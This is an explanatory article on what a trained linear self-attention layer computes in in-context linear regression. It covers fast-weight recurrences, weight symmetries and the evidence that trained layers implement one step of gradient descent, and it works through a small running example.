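# What a trained linear self-attention layer computes in context

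## Linear self-attention and the regression task used to study it

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a kind of neural network whose central operation, attention, combines information from different positions of the input. Linear self-attention is attention without the softmax function. Only multiplication and addition remain, so researchers can often work out on paper what a trained layer computes and write it as a short formula with the layer's weights as coefficients.

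Most studies of linear self-attention aim to understand in-context learning. Given a few French words with their English translations, and then one more French word, a model such as GPT-3 can often translate the last word without any change to its weights. The same weights must therefore produce a different rule for each prompt. This computation is far too large to write out for a full language model, but it takes only a few lines of algebra for one linear layer and a small regression problem.

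### From softmax attention to the linear layer

The input to a Transformer is a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers. A token represents a piece of text in a language model, but in the regression task below it holds one data point. The tokens form the columns of a matrix, E.

The architecture comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who defined attention through three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Each is the token multiplied by a trained matrix (W_Q, W_K or W_V). To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with every token's key, which gives one score per token. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. With these weights the layer forms a weighted sum of the values. A last matrix, the projection W_P,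 maps the sum back to the shape of a token, and the residual connection adds the result to the old token instead of overwriting it. For the whole matrix at once, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write this as

E becomes E + W_P W_V E · softmax((W_K E)ᵀ W_Q E / ρ),

where ρ is a fixed scaling constant and the softmax acts on each column separately.

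Take the softmax away and the trained matrices stand next to each other in pairs. They can then merge into two weight products, P = W_P W_V and Q = W_Kᵀ W_Q. With ρ set to N, the number of labelled examples in the prompt, the layer is

E becomes E + P E (Eᵀ Q E)/N.

This is the linear self-attention layer, or LSA. Merging the matrices does not reduce what the layer can express, provided the query and key vectors (and likewise the values) have at least as many entries as a token. However, the four original matrices cannot be recovered from the layer's behaviour. Even P and Q are fixed only up to scale, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Anyone comparing trained weights with a formula has to correct for this scaling first.

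"Linear" refers to the step from scores to weights. The layer's output is cubic in the tokens, since E occurs three times in the update. An appendix to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) describes the change as replacing the softmax with a mean. If two tokens have scores 1 and 2, softmax gives them weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, whereas the linear layer counts the second twice as much as the first. The linear layer also subtracts the value of a token with a negative score, which softmax attention cannot do because its weights are always positive. Without the softmax, the multiplications can also be done in a different order, so that the layer becomes a running sum over tokens.

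### In-context linear regression

In-context learning is difficult to study in large language models because it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a task from the prompt or recognised it from its training data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether training can produce a model that learns a whole class of functions from examples in its input. Their simplest class was the linear functions. For every prompt, they drew a new random weight vector w, which was not included in the prompt, and random inputs x_i. They then computed labels y_i = wᵀx_i and trained the model to predict the next label from the pairs before it.

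Their model was a GPT-2-style softmax Transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and the inputs had 20 dimensions. The model's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, where least squares recovers w exactly, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain these results, because even the best match among the 32 million random weight vectors seen in training would leave an error of around 0.2 on a new prompt.

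The task became standard partly because the experimenter controls the distribution of inputs, rules and noise, and knows the best achievable prediction. Linear regression also has several textbook solutions whose predictions differ when data are scarce, so researchers can test which of them a trained model resembles. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) chose linear regression as a test-bed for that reason. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) still presents it as the standard framework.

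Theorists studying the linear layer usually combine each input and its label into one token, (x_i, y_i), of d + 1 numbers, where d is the dimension of x. The final token, (x_q, 0), contains the query input and a zero in place of its label. The zero is the same in every prompt, so it reveals nothing about the answer. From here on, "query" means this unlabelled input, and "query vector" means the vector used inside attention. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add that using separate tokens for inputs and labels, as Garg and colleagues do, would introduce additional attention scores between input and label tokens and complicate the analysis.

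After one pass through the layer, the zero slot holds the prediction, ŷ. Training adjusts P and Q to minimize the average squared difference between ŷ and the true label over many prompts, usually each with its own w. P and Q stay fixed at test time.

Multiplying out the layer shows which of its weights matter. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Only the last row of P and the first d columns of Q have any effect on ŷ. Write the last row of P as (pᵀ, c), and split those columns of Q into a d × d block A and a bottom row bᵀ. Let s = Σ y_i x_i, the label-input sum. Then

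ŷ = (1/N) [ c sᵀA x_q + c (Σ y_i²) bᵀx_q + pᵀ(Σ x_i x_iᵀ + x_q x_qᵀ) A x_q + (pᵀs)(bᵀx_q) ].

The first term is the useful one. The second contains the labels only through their squares, which reveal the size of w and little about its direction, and the third contains no labels at all. In the fourth, s survives only as its component along the single direction p, and when the task has no preferred direction there is no reason for p to be anything but zero. With p and b at zero and c at one, what remains is

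ŷ = sᵀA x_q / N,

a form that trained layers come close to on the basic task. The query's own token adds nothing to s, because its label slot is zero. Some papers exclude that token from the sum altogether, among them Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, who introduced the letters P and Q for the two products. They also read the prediction out with a minus sign, so their optimal Q has the opposite sign to the one here.

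### Why theorists drop the softmax

Researchers study linear self-attention mainly because it is easier to analyse. That would be a weak reason if the simplification removed the behaviour worth studying, but some evidence suggests it does not. On linear regression, von Oswald and colleagues needed two softmax heads (attention units running in parallel) to match a single linear head. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, compared three-layer linear and softmax networks on the same task and found that the linear one reached a lower loss, and faster. Their linear networks also reproduced oddities of full Transformer training. The optimiser Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, beat plain stochastic gradient descent by a wide margin, and the gradient noise was heavy-tailed.

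The simplification limits the layer when labels depend nonlinearly on the inputs. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of a reduced linear layer in the limit of high dimension, for Gaussian inputs and labels of the form y = f(wᵀx) plus noise. The layer extracts the linear part of f, and the rest of f acts as extra noise. This puts a floor on the error that more pretraining data or more varied tasks cannot remove. If f has no linear part, as with a square, context of any length is useless to the layer. The regression task therefore suits linear attention unusually well, and good results on it are weak evidence of how the layer would do on other tasks.

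Researchers still use linear self-attention. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) apply the same layer, including P and Q, to reinforcement learning in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses a softmax-free layer with the regression task. Letey and colleagues point out that variants of linear attention are also becoming more common in working models, though with gates and other update rules that the bare layer lacks.

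### The standard estimators

Four textbook methods for estimating w from the context serve as points of comparison for the layer. Let X be the matrix with rows x_iᵀ and y the vector of labels, so Xᵀy is the label-input sum s.

A gradient step starts from some guess w and moves against the gradient of the squared error L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wᵀx_i − y_i)²:

w becomes w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (wᵀx_i − y_i) x_i

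and η is the step size. Starting from w = 0, the first term inside the bracket vanishes and the new weights are (η/N) s. Garg and colleagues had included nearly this estimator, the plain average of y_i x_i, among their baselines, and it did far worse than their trained Transformer.

One weakness of the plain step is easy to see. If the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, then s/N is roughly Λw, not w, and the step gives too much weight to directions in which the inputs vary most. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient to correct for this. The step is then

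w becomes w − Aᵀ∇L(w),

which from zero gives Aᵀs/N and the prediction sᵀA x_q / N. A matrix near Λ⁻¹ undoes the distortion. The transpose keeps A the same matrix as the block of Q above; Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, observes that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues and several later papers omit it. That is harmless as long as A is symmetric.

Least squares goes straight to the weights with the smallest squared error,

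w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ s,

provided the inputs span all d dimensions; with fewer examples many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors, and its solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ s.

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which helps when labels are noisy. If the entries of w are independent standard Gaussians and the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ², ridge regression with λ = σ² gives the best possible prediction on average.

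All four estimators multiply s by a matrix, provided the gradient steps start from zero. The two gradient steps can use a matrix chosen before seeing the context. Least squares and ridge regression need a new matrix for each context, and computing it involves an inverse. Mahankali and colleagues point out that a single linear layer cannot produce that inverse exactly, because its effective weights are at most quadratic in the context inputs.

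### A running example

In this example, d = 2, N = 3 and the hidden rule is w = (2, −1). Each column of this table is a token, so the three rows of numbers form the matrix E.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Label slot | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The true answer for the query is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. The label-input sum is

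s = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 0),

and XᵀX = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], written row by row. Its inverse is (1/3)·[[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying that by s gives (2, −1), so least squares recovers the rule and predicts exactly 3, as it must with noiseless labels and inputs that span the plane.

| Estimator | Estimated weights | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step from zero, η = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
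| Preconditioned step, A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Least squares | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (9/8, −3/8) | 1.5 |

The plain step leaves the second weight at zero for any step size η, because the −1 from the second example and the +1 from the third cancel in the second entry of s. Raising η to 3 coincidentally gives the right prediction for this query, but the estimated weights are then (3, 0), which predict 0 for the input (0, 1), where the true label is −1. The preconditioned step succeeds because its matrix, 3(XᵀX)⁻¹, is computed from these three inputs. The same matrix would work for any noiseless linear labels on these inputs but would generally fail on other inputs, whereas a trained layer has to use one A for every prompt.

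## The layer as a running sum of outer products (1992 to 2021)

Several facts about linear self-attention follow only from reordering its multiplications, so they hold for any weights, trained or random. They explain how the layer can process a context of any length in a fixed amount of memory, and they limit what anyone can learn from inspecting its trained matrices.

### The recurrence

Let v_j, k_j and q_j be the value, key and query vectors of token j. The projection W_P and the factor 1/N act on the result afterwards, so they can wait. Without the softmax, attention at position t produces

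o_t = Σ v_j (k_jᵀq_t),

where the sum runs over the tokens up to and including t. (In the regression task only the output at the query matters, and the query comes last, so leaving out later tokens changes nothing.) In this form the layer has to keep every key and value, because each new query vector needs a score against all of them. But k_jᵀq_t is a single number, so the brackets can move:

o_t = (Σ v_j k_jᵀ) q_t.

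Each v_j k_jᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v_j times the b-th entry of k_j. The sum in brackets no longer involves q_t. Calling it S_t turns the layer into a recurrence:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, starting from S_0 = 0, with output S_t q_t.

Once the layer has added a token's outer product to S, it can discard the token. S stays the same size however long the context is, and the order of the examples does not affect the final sum. Softmax attention cannot be reduced to a fixed-size sum in this way, because the exponential of k_jᵀq_t cannot be written as the inner product of two finite vectors, one computed from the key and the other from the query.

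In the running example, take the labels as values and the inputs as keys. The state is then a single row of two numbers.

| Example | Outer product added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·(1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | −1·(0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | 1·(1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The last state is the label-input sum s, so the layer makes the same prediction as the plain gradient step. In the middle row, after two examples, the state happens to equal the hidden rule, w = (2, −1). The third example agrees with that rule, but adding it still moves the state away from it, because the amount added does not depend on what the state already contains.

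### Fast weights and linear Transformers

The recurrence is older than the Transformer. Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991) and *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describe a pair of feedforward networks. Gradient descent trains the slow network, whose outputs change the fast network's weights at every time step. The fast weights serve as short-term memory. They were attractive for storage because a network has many more weights than units, and the 1992 article suggests that a single weight may be enough to hold a piece of information over time.

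The simplest design gives the slow network one output per fast weight, which requires too many outputs when the fast network is large. Schmidhuber's alternative has one output s_a for each unit a that fast connections leave and one output s_b for each unit b that they enter, and it changes the weight from a to b by s_a s_b. Together these changes form an outer product. For a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the slow network then needs 200 outputs instead of 10,000.

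The 1991 experiments were tiny. In one, the fast network had to switch its output on at the first event B after an event A, with delays of any length between the two. The system learned this within 800 time steps using outer products, and within 300 using one output per weight. With only three fast weights, though, outer products saved nothing. A logistic function also kept every fast weight between 0 and 1, so the update was not yet a plain sum. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, credit the purely additive rule to the 1992 article. They note that Kohonen's 1972 work had already used a sum of outer products to store pairs of patterns. Earlier proposals for fast-changing weights lacked a way to learn how the weights should change.

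Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived the same recurrence while trying to make attention faster. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. They replaced the exponential score with φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ is a fixed function applied to both vectors. Reproducing the softmax exactly would require a φ with infinitely many entries, so they chose a simple function that keeps all scores positive. Their model keeps a running sum of the outer products of φ(k_j) and v_j, and another of the φ(k_j) alone, which supplies the divisor that makes the attention weights add up to one. Total computation then grows in proportion to sequence length, and each new token takes the same time and memory to generate. On very long sequences, their model generated output up to 4000 times faster than a standard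 Transformer.

The layer in the regression studies is even simpler because it omits φ and the second sum. According to Irie and Gershman, later work on linear Transformers found the divisor unnecessary in practice.

Schlag and colleagues (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the two lines of work are formally equivalent. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V act as the slow network, and S_t holds the fast weights. In-context learning is usually defined as learning while the model's weights stay fixed at test time, but here only the slow weights stay fixed. The layer rebuilds the fast weights for each prompt and applies them to the query.

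### Capacity and the delta rule

A matrix of fixed size can store only so much. Suppose that someone wants back the value stored under the key k_i, and multiplies the state by that key:

S k_i = v_i (k_iᵀk_i) + Σ v_j (k_jᵀk_i), where the sum runs over all j other than i.

The sum is interference from the other pairs. It vanishes for every choice of values only if k_i is orthogonal to all the other keys, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 mutually orthogonal vectors. In Schlag and colleagues' retrieval tests with 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs. Softmax attention is less prone to interference because the exponential separates close scores. Irie and Gershman conclude that without such a sharp retrieval function, even a memory that keeps every key and value is no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix.

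This limit is less serious for linear regression, because the layer does not need to return individual labels and the rule w has only d entries. Overlap between keys is even useful, since the query is usually an input that is not in the context. But the overlap also causes the distortion that preconditioning is meant to correct.

Schlag and colleagues proposed replacing the additive update with the delta rule, an error-correcting update that Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960:

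S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1)k_t) k_tᵀ.

The layer first computes the value that the current state gives for the new key. It then adds only the difference from the new value, scaled by a step size β_t computed from the token. With β_t = 1, the first two updates in the running example are the same as before. At the third, the state (2, −1) already gives the correct label for (1, 1), so the difference is zero and the state stays at the true rule. This result depends on the order of the examples. If example 3 comes before example 2, the delta rule ends at (1, −1), whereas the plain sum ends at (3, 0) in any order.

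The two updates are gradient steps on different losses. In Irie and Gershman's comparison, the delta rule descends the squared error ½‖v_t − S k_t‖² on the current pair, while the additive rule descends −v_tᵀS k_t, which has no error term and no minimum. They report that DeltaNet, the model built on the delta rule, has consistently beaten the additive rule on language modelling, games and other tasks. Several newer models modify these rules. Mamba2 adds a factor to the additive rule that shrinks the old state at each step, and Gated DeltaNet adds such a factor to the delta rule. The regression theory mostly concerns the plain sum, so its formulas do not apply to these models without changes.

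### Four terms in the prediction

In the regression task the keys and values are themselves linear functions of the tokens e_j = (x_j, y_j). The weights therefore come out of the sum, and the state is

S = W_V G W_Kᵀ, with G = Σ e_j e_jᵀ.

G contains no trained weights. Two contexts with the same G lead to the same prediction for every query, whatever the layer has learned. In blocks,

G = [[M, s], [sᵀ, Y]],

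where M = Σ x_j x_jᵀ is the input second-moment matrix (here a sum, not an average), s is the label-input sum and Y = Σ y_j² is the sum of squared labels. Over the context examples alone M equals XᵀX, and in the running example Y = 6.

The prediction is (1/N) (pᵀ, c) G [A; bᵀ] x_q, where (pᵀ, c) is the last row of P and [A; bᵀ], the block A stacked above the row bᵀ, is the first d columns of Q. Multiplying this out gives the four-term expansion of Lu and colleagues, in which each term pairs one value-side block (pᵀ or c) with one key-query block (A or bᵀ).

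| Term, before dividing by N | Taken from the context | Value-side block | Key-query block |
|---|---|---|---|
| c sᵀA x_q | label-input sum s | c | A |
| (pᵀs)(bᵀx_q) | label-input sum s | p | b |
| pᵀM A x_q | second moments M | p | A |
| c Y bᵀx_q | squared labels Y | c | b |

The blocks p and b are off the diagonal of P and Q. The block p carries input entries into the label slot, and b lets a token's label affect its score. If both are zero, only the term c sᵀA x_q remains. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent keeps both at zero if they start there.

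Lu and colleagues set only p to zero. The prediction then depends on the weights only through the products cA and cb, and is linear in their entries. Fitting the layer to a set of training prompts becomes a ridge regression with a closed-form solution, which made their exact error analysis possible.

### The query's own token

The recurrence adds token t before reading out at position t, so the final sum includes the query. Because the query's label is zero, s and Y don't change, but M gains x_q x_qᵀ. In the running example, M changes from [[2, 1], [1, 2]] to [[3, 0], [0, 3]]. One token has this large an effect because N is only 3.

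Including the query token in the sum affects the prediction only when p is nonzero. For example, if A is the identity, c = 1, b = 0 and p = (1, 0), the layer predicts 2 with the query token and 4/3 without it. With p = 0, it predicts 1 either way. The query token adds (pᵀx_q)(x_qᵀA x_q)/N, which is cubic in x_q, so for a given context a layer with nonzero p is usually not linear in x_q. Mahankali and colleagues leave the query token out, so their layer applies a linear rule to x_q whatever its weights.

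In other settings the mask is harder to do without. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, considers regression on one variable with an intercept, where each token is (1, x, y). Centring the data requires the mean of the context inputs, but an unmasked sum also includes the query's input. Hagiwara argues that the attention weights cannot correct for this, because a sum of products over tokens does not identify which token was the query.

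### Different weights, same function

Each row of the four-term table contains one block from P and one from Q, so multiplying P by a nonzero constant and dividing Q by the same constant leaves every term unchanged. Only the product cA is meaningful, so entries near 5 in a trained A are not evidence of a large step size, since c may be near 0.01.

Softmax attention does not allow this exchange of scale between P and Q, since rescaling Q would change the scores inside the exponential. It does allow scale to move between the query and key matrices, or between the value and output matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which multiplying a head's query matrix by a constant and dividing its key matrix by the same constant preserves every score. The same rescaling works for the value and output matrices. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts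 Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses a more general version for queries and keys, with any invertible matrix in place of the constant. Both papers therefore treat the products, not the separate matrices, as the quantities to measure. In the linear layer, working with P and Q removes the freedom within each pair of matrices, but scale can still move between P and Q.

Correcting the scale may still not be enough. The two terms that contain s add up to

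sᵀ(cA + p bᵀ)x_q,

so the matrix that acts on the label-input sum is cA + p bᵀ, and cA on its own gives the wrong preconditioner unless p or b is zero. A layer with A = 0 can even use the labels through p and b alone, although only along one direction.

Like the weights, the state is not unique. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) point out that if W_V is invertible, one can replace the key matrix with W_V and adjust the query matrix to compensate. The state is then symmetric, so a layer on tokens of four numbers needs to store only 10 numbers instead of 16. A gated recurrent network that they trained to imitate such a layer used exactly 10 units to store the state.

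Hagiwara gives a small example in which the inputs differ as well. Let the tokens be (1, a_n, b_n), with totals a = Σ a_n and b = Σ b_n (ordinary numbers here, unrelated to the block b). Hagiwara's layer has three weight matrices, and the example sets two of them to keep only the constant first entry of each token. The layer then computes the column totals (N, a, b) and multiplies them by the remaining matrix, W_2. Compare two cases:

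- With tokens (1, a_n, b_n) and W_2 = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]], the output is (0, a, b) at every position.
- With tokens (1, a_n, a_n + b_n) and W_2 = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 1, −1], [0, 0, 1]], the totals are (N, a, a + b). The −1 subtracts a from the last total, so the output is again (0, a, b).

For instance, the tokens (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 4) give (0, 3, 7) in the first case. Their recoded versions, (1, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 6), give (0, 3, 7) in the second. Someone who saw only the second W_2 might conclude that the layer computes a difference between two features, when it only reverses the earlier recoding. This problem arises once a trained embedding or another attention layer comes first, but not in a single layer that receives the raw pairs (x_i, y_i), because its input format is fixed.

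Hagiwara trained a two-layer network with layer normalisation to reproduce least-squares predictions, and analysed the most accurate of ten runs. The output matched the least-squares formula almost perfectly. But when Hagiwara split the output into contributions from the query position and the context positions, both contained terms that the formula lacks. One was the mean label divided by the input variance, with coefficient 0.722 in one part and −0.720 in the other. These terms nearly cancel in the sum, so analysing either part alone would have suggested a more complicated algorithm than the whole network carries out.

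*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) uses algebraic geometry to describe which weight settings give the same function in attention networks without normalisation, for any number of layers. The results hold for all but exceptional weights.

For a single layer there is a simpler safeguard, which is to compare functions instead of matrices. With the query token masked out, differentiating the prediction with respect to x_q gives the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the context:

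(1/N) [ (cAᵀ + b pᵀ)s + AᵀM p + cY b ].

Equivalent settings of P and Q all give the same vector, which can be compared directly with the weights from a gradient step, least squares or ridge regression on the same examples.

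## Trained weights that match one step of gradient descent (2022)

The recurrence holds for any weights, so it doesn't tell us which weights training produces. Two groups studied that question in late 2022, and both proposed that Transformers learn in context by something like gradient descent. In a November paper, Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of full Transformers with those of textbook estimators. In December, von Oswald and colleagues gave a construction small enough that they could look for it directly in the trained weights of a linear layer.

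### A gradient step inside one layer

Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues states that a single linear layer can carry out one gradient step on the context. Let w_0 be the weights from which the step starts. With one label per example, their matrices are, in blocks,

W_K = W_Q = [[I, 0], [0, 0]], W_V = [[0, 0], [w_0ᵀ, −1]], W_P = ηI.

(They put the factor 1/N in the projection, whereas here it is part of the layer.) The update of token j is then as follows.

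1. Every context token i has the key vector (x_i, 0), and token j has the query vector (x_j, 0), so the score is x_iᵀx_j.
2. The value vector of token i is (0, w_0ᵀx_i − y_i). Its last entry is the error that the starting weights make on example i.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results over the context and multiplies by η/N. The inputs stay as they are, and the label slot of token j changes by (η/N) Σ (w_0ᵀx_i − y_i) x_iᵀx_j, which is η∇L(w_0)ᵀx_j.
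4. A gradient step changes the weights by Δw = −η∇L(w_0). The change in the label slot is therefore −Δwᵀx_j, and y_j becomes y_j − Δwᵀx_j.

So the layer changes the labels, whereas ordinary gradient descent changes the weights. The two are equivalent because the error of the updated weights on the original label, (w_0 + Δw)ᵀx_j − y_j, equals the error of the original weights on the updated label, w_0ᵀx_j − (y_j − Δwᵀx_j). A second layer could take another step from the updated labels without any token having to store w.

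The query's slot starts at −w_0ᵀx_q and ends at −(w_0 + Δw)ᵀx_q. The final value is the negative of the prediction after the step, so the read-out multiplies it by −1. If w_0 = 0, the slot starts at zero, as in the regression task, and the prediction is (η/N) sᵀx_q. In the weight products, A is then the identity, c = −η, and p and b are zero. If w_0 is nonzero, p = ηw_0 and the sum must leave out the query token.

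In the running example, take η = 1/2, so that η/N = 1/6.

| | Score with the query (1, −1) | Value in the label slot | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Example 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Example 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The products add up to −3. Multiplying by 1/6 gives −0.5, which the read-out turns into a prediction of 0.5. An ordinary gradient step gives the weights (1/6)·(3, 0) = (0.5, 0), which also produce a prediction of 0.5. The same layer changes the context labels from 2, −1 and 1 to 1.5, −1 and 0.5, which are the original labels minus the new weights' predictions.

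### Tests on trained layers

Because a construction shows only what a layer could do, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers with N = d = 10 to find out what training produces. They drew each input entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and each hidden rule from a standard Gaussian, added no noise to the labels, and used new tasks at every training step. They used the constructed layer with w_0 = 0 as a control. Its only free parameter is η, which they set by a line search for the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

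They compared the trained layer with the control on 10,000 further tasks. They measured the distance between the two predictions, and both the cosine similarity and the distance between the predictions' derivatives with respect to the query input (the fitted weight vectors). The layer and the control agreed almost perfectly on all three measures, and their losses were the same.

The equal loss is informative because it is high. Least squares would make no error with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions. By direct calculation, the best single step for these inputs has η ≈ 1.5 and leaves about half of the variance of the labels unexplained, so a layer with the same loss is clearly not computing least squares. Two layers could still reach equal losses by making errors on different prompts, so the derivatives are used to compare the fitted weights prompt by prompt. The cosine ignores the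 length of those weight vectors, so the distance is needed as well. All three measures are averages over prompts like those in training, so they would miss a disagreement on unusual ones.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, accepts the single-layer result and also considers the derivative cosine the most telling measure. But it finds the match unsurprising because a gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear map, and so is almost certain to appear in a linear layer. That explanation is too broad, since least squares is also linear in the query and the layer does not compute it. A narrower explanation works if p and b are zero, which leaves only cA to learn. The input distribution is unchanged by swapping two coordinates or flipping the sign of one, so no direction is special and the best A is a multiple of the identity. Training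 then only has to find the step size. Mahankali and colleagues later proved that one gradient step is optimal for Gaussian inputs.

Von Oswald and colleagues ran further checks beyond comparing outputs. In the first, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. Since scale can move between P and Q, they divided the trained Q by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied P by the same number, then took the midpoint between the trained and constructed products. The averaged layer had the same loss as the other two. Averaging two unrelated solutions would usually give something worse than either, so this is good evidence that the trained weights lie close to the construction, though the test cannot detect differences that have little effect on the loss. They also plotted the rescaled matrices, which matched the construction by eye.

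The second check used inputs drawn between −α and α, or hidden rules multiplied by α, after training with α = 1. The trained layer and gradient descent had matching losses in both cases, and both deteriorated quickly as the inputs grew. With inputs four times as large, the step in the running example predicts 32 where the true answer is 12. For one linear layer, scaling the inputs adds almost nothing to the test. Without noise, the labels grow with the inputs, so every token grows by the factor α, and an output that is cubic in the tokens grows by α³ whatever the weights. Two linear layers that agree at α = 1 therefore agree at every α. Scaling the rules is slightly more useful because it would expose a term that contains squared labels or no labels, which does not grow in proportion to the labels. But least squares would also pass, as would any method whose predictions are linear in the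 labels.

A variant in an appendix, where the inputs came from a normal, exponential or Laplace distribution chosen at random, is more convincing. Exponential inputs are all positive, so they share a direction, unlike uniform inputs between −1 and 1, and errors in the off-diagonal entries of A would add up along that direction. The single layer again behaved like gradient descent.

The third check was to apply the trained layer repeatedly to its own output. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly. The step size that is best for a single step is too large to repeat, because on some prompts it overshoots in the direction in which the inputs vary most, and each repetition enlarges the overshoot. With every update multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily, and equally, for 50 steps. Repetition also involves entries of P and Q that did not affect the training loss, such as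 the rows of P that would change the inputs. The match suggests that those entries stayed near their tiny initial values. With other multipliers, gradient descent did slightly better than the layer, so the two are not identical, and 50 repetitions can magnify a difference that is too small to see after one.

The match with gradient descent depends on a varied training set. A layer trained on a small fixed set of tasks, such as 128, failed to align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 tasks, the alignment was again almost perfect.

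### Evidence from predictions and probes

Akyürek and colleagues studied complete Transformers, which have softmax attention and a small feedforward network (an MLP) after each attention layer. They built their constructions from four operations: moving entries between tokens, multiplying, dividing, and applying an affine map. In one construction, a fixed number of layers performs a gradient step on a single example, with a hidden width proportional to d. In the other, a fixed number of layers updates a ridge regression solution when one example arrives, by means of the Sherman–Morrison formula:

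(B + x xᵀ)⁻¹ = B⁻¹ − (B⁻¹x xᵀB⁻¹)/(1 + xᵀB⁻¹x).

The formula computes the new inverse from the old one with a single division by a number. Using it requires a network width proportional to d², because the network has to store the whole matrix. Both constructions process one example at a time and repeat their block of layers for each one. Von Oswald and colleagues object that it is unclear whether training ever finds such weights.

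Like Garg and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues compared the Transformer's predictions with those of textbook estimators instead of examining its weights. One measure was the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions. For the other, they fitted a linear rule to the Transformer's predictions on each prompt and compared the rule's weights with the estimator's. On noiseless data, a 16-layer model agreed with least squares to within a squared difference of 0.01. With noisy labels, it agreed with ridge regression at the best possible penalty.

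Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. A one-layer model was closer to a single gradient step than to any other estimator, but the fit was poor in absolute terms. This result is much weaker than the one for the linear layer, and the softmax is one likely reason. The second measure was also incomplete when the context held fewer examples than the input had dimensions, because the Transformer's predictions were then not entirely linear in the query, so no weight vector fully describes them.

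The same authors then trained probes, small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes could recover the label-input sum s from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. The network encoded both nonlinearly. Because a flexible probe may compute a quantity that the network itself never computes, the authors added a control task for comparison.

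Finding s before the weights is suggestive, but it does not identify the algorithm, because gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares all start from s. Probing also does not show whether later layers use the information it finds.

### Why matching weights is stronger evidence

Akyürek and colleagues say their comparison is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the function a system computes, not the steps it takes to compute it. Gradient descent with enough small steps, Newton's method and direct inversion of XᵀX all reach the least-squares solution, so a 16-layer model that predicts like least squares could be using any of them, or none of them.

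Looking at the intermediate layers narrows the choice only a little. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) treats the predictions after successive layers as successive estimates and finds that they improve at the rate of a second-order method. Such methods, which include Newton's method, converge much faster than gradient descent. However, the researchers had to train a new read-out for every layer to obtain those predictions, so the estimates depend partly on read-outs that the original network does not have.

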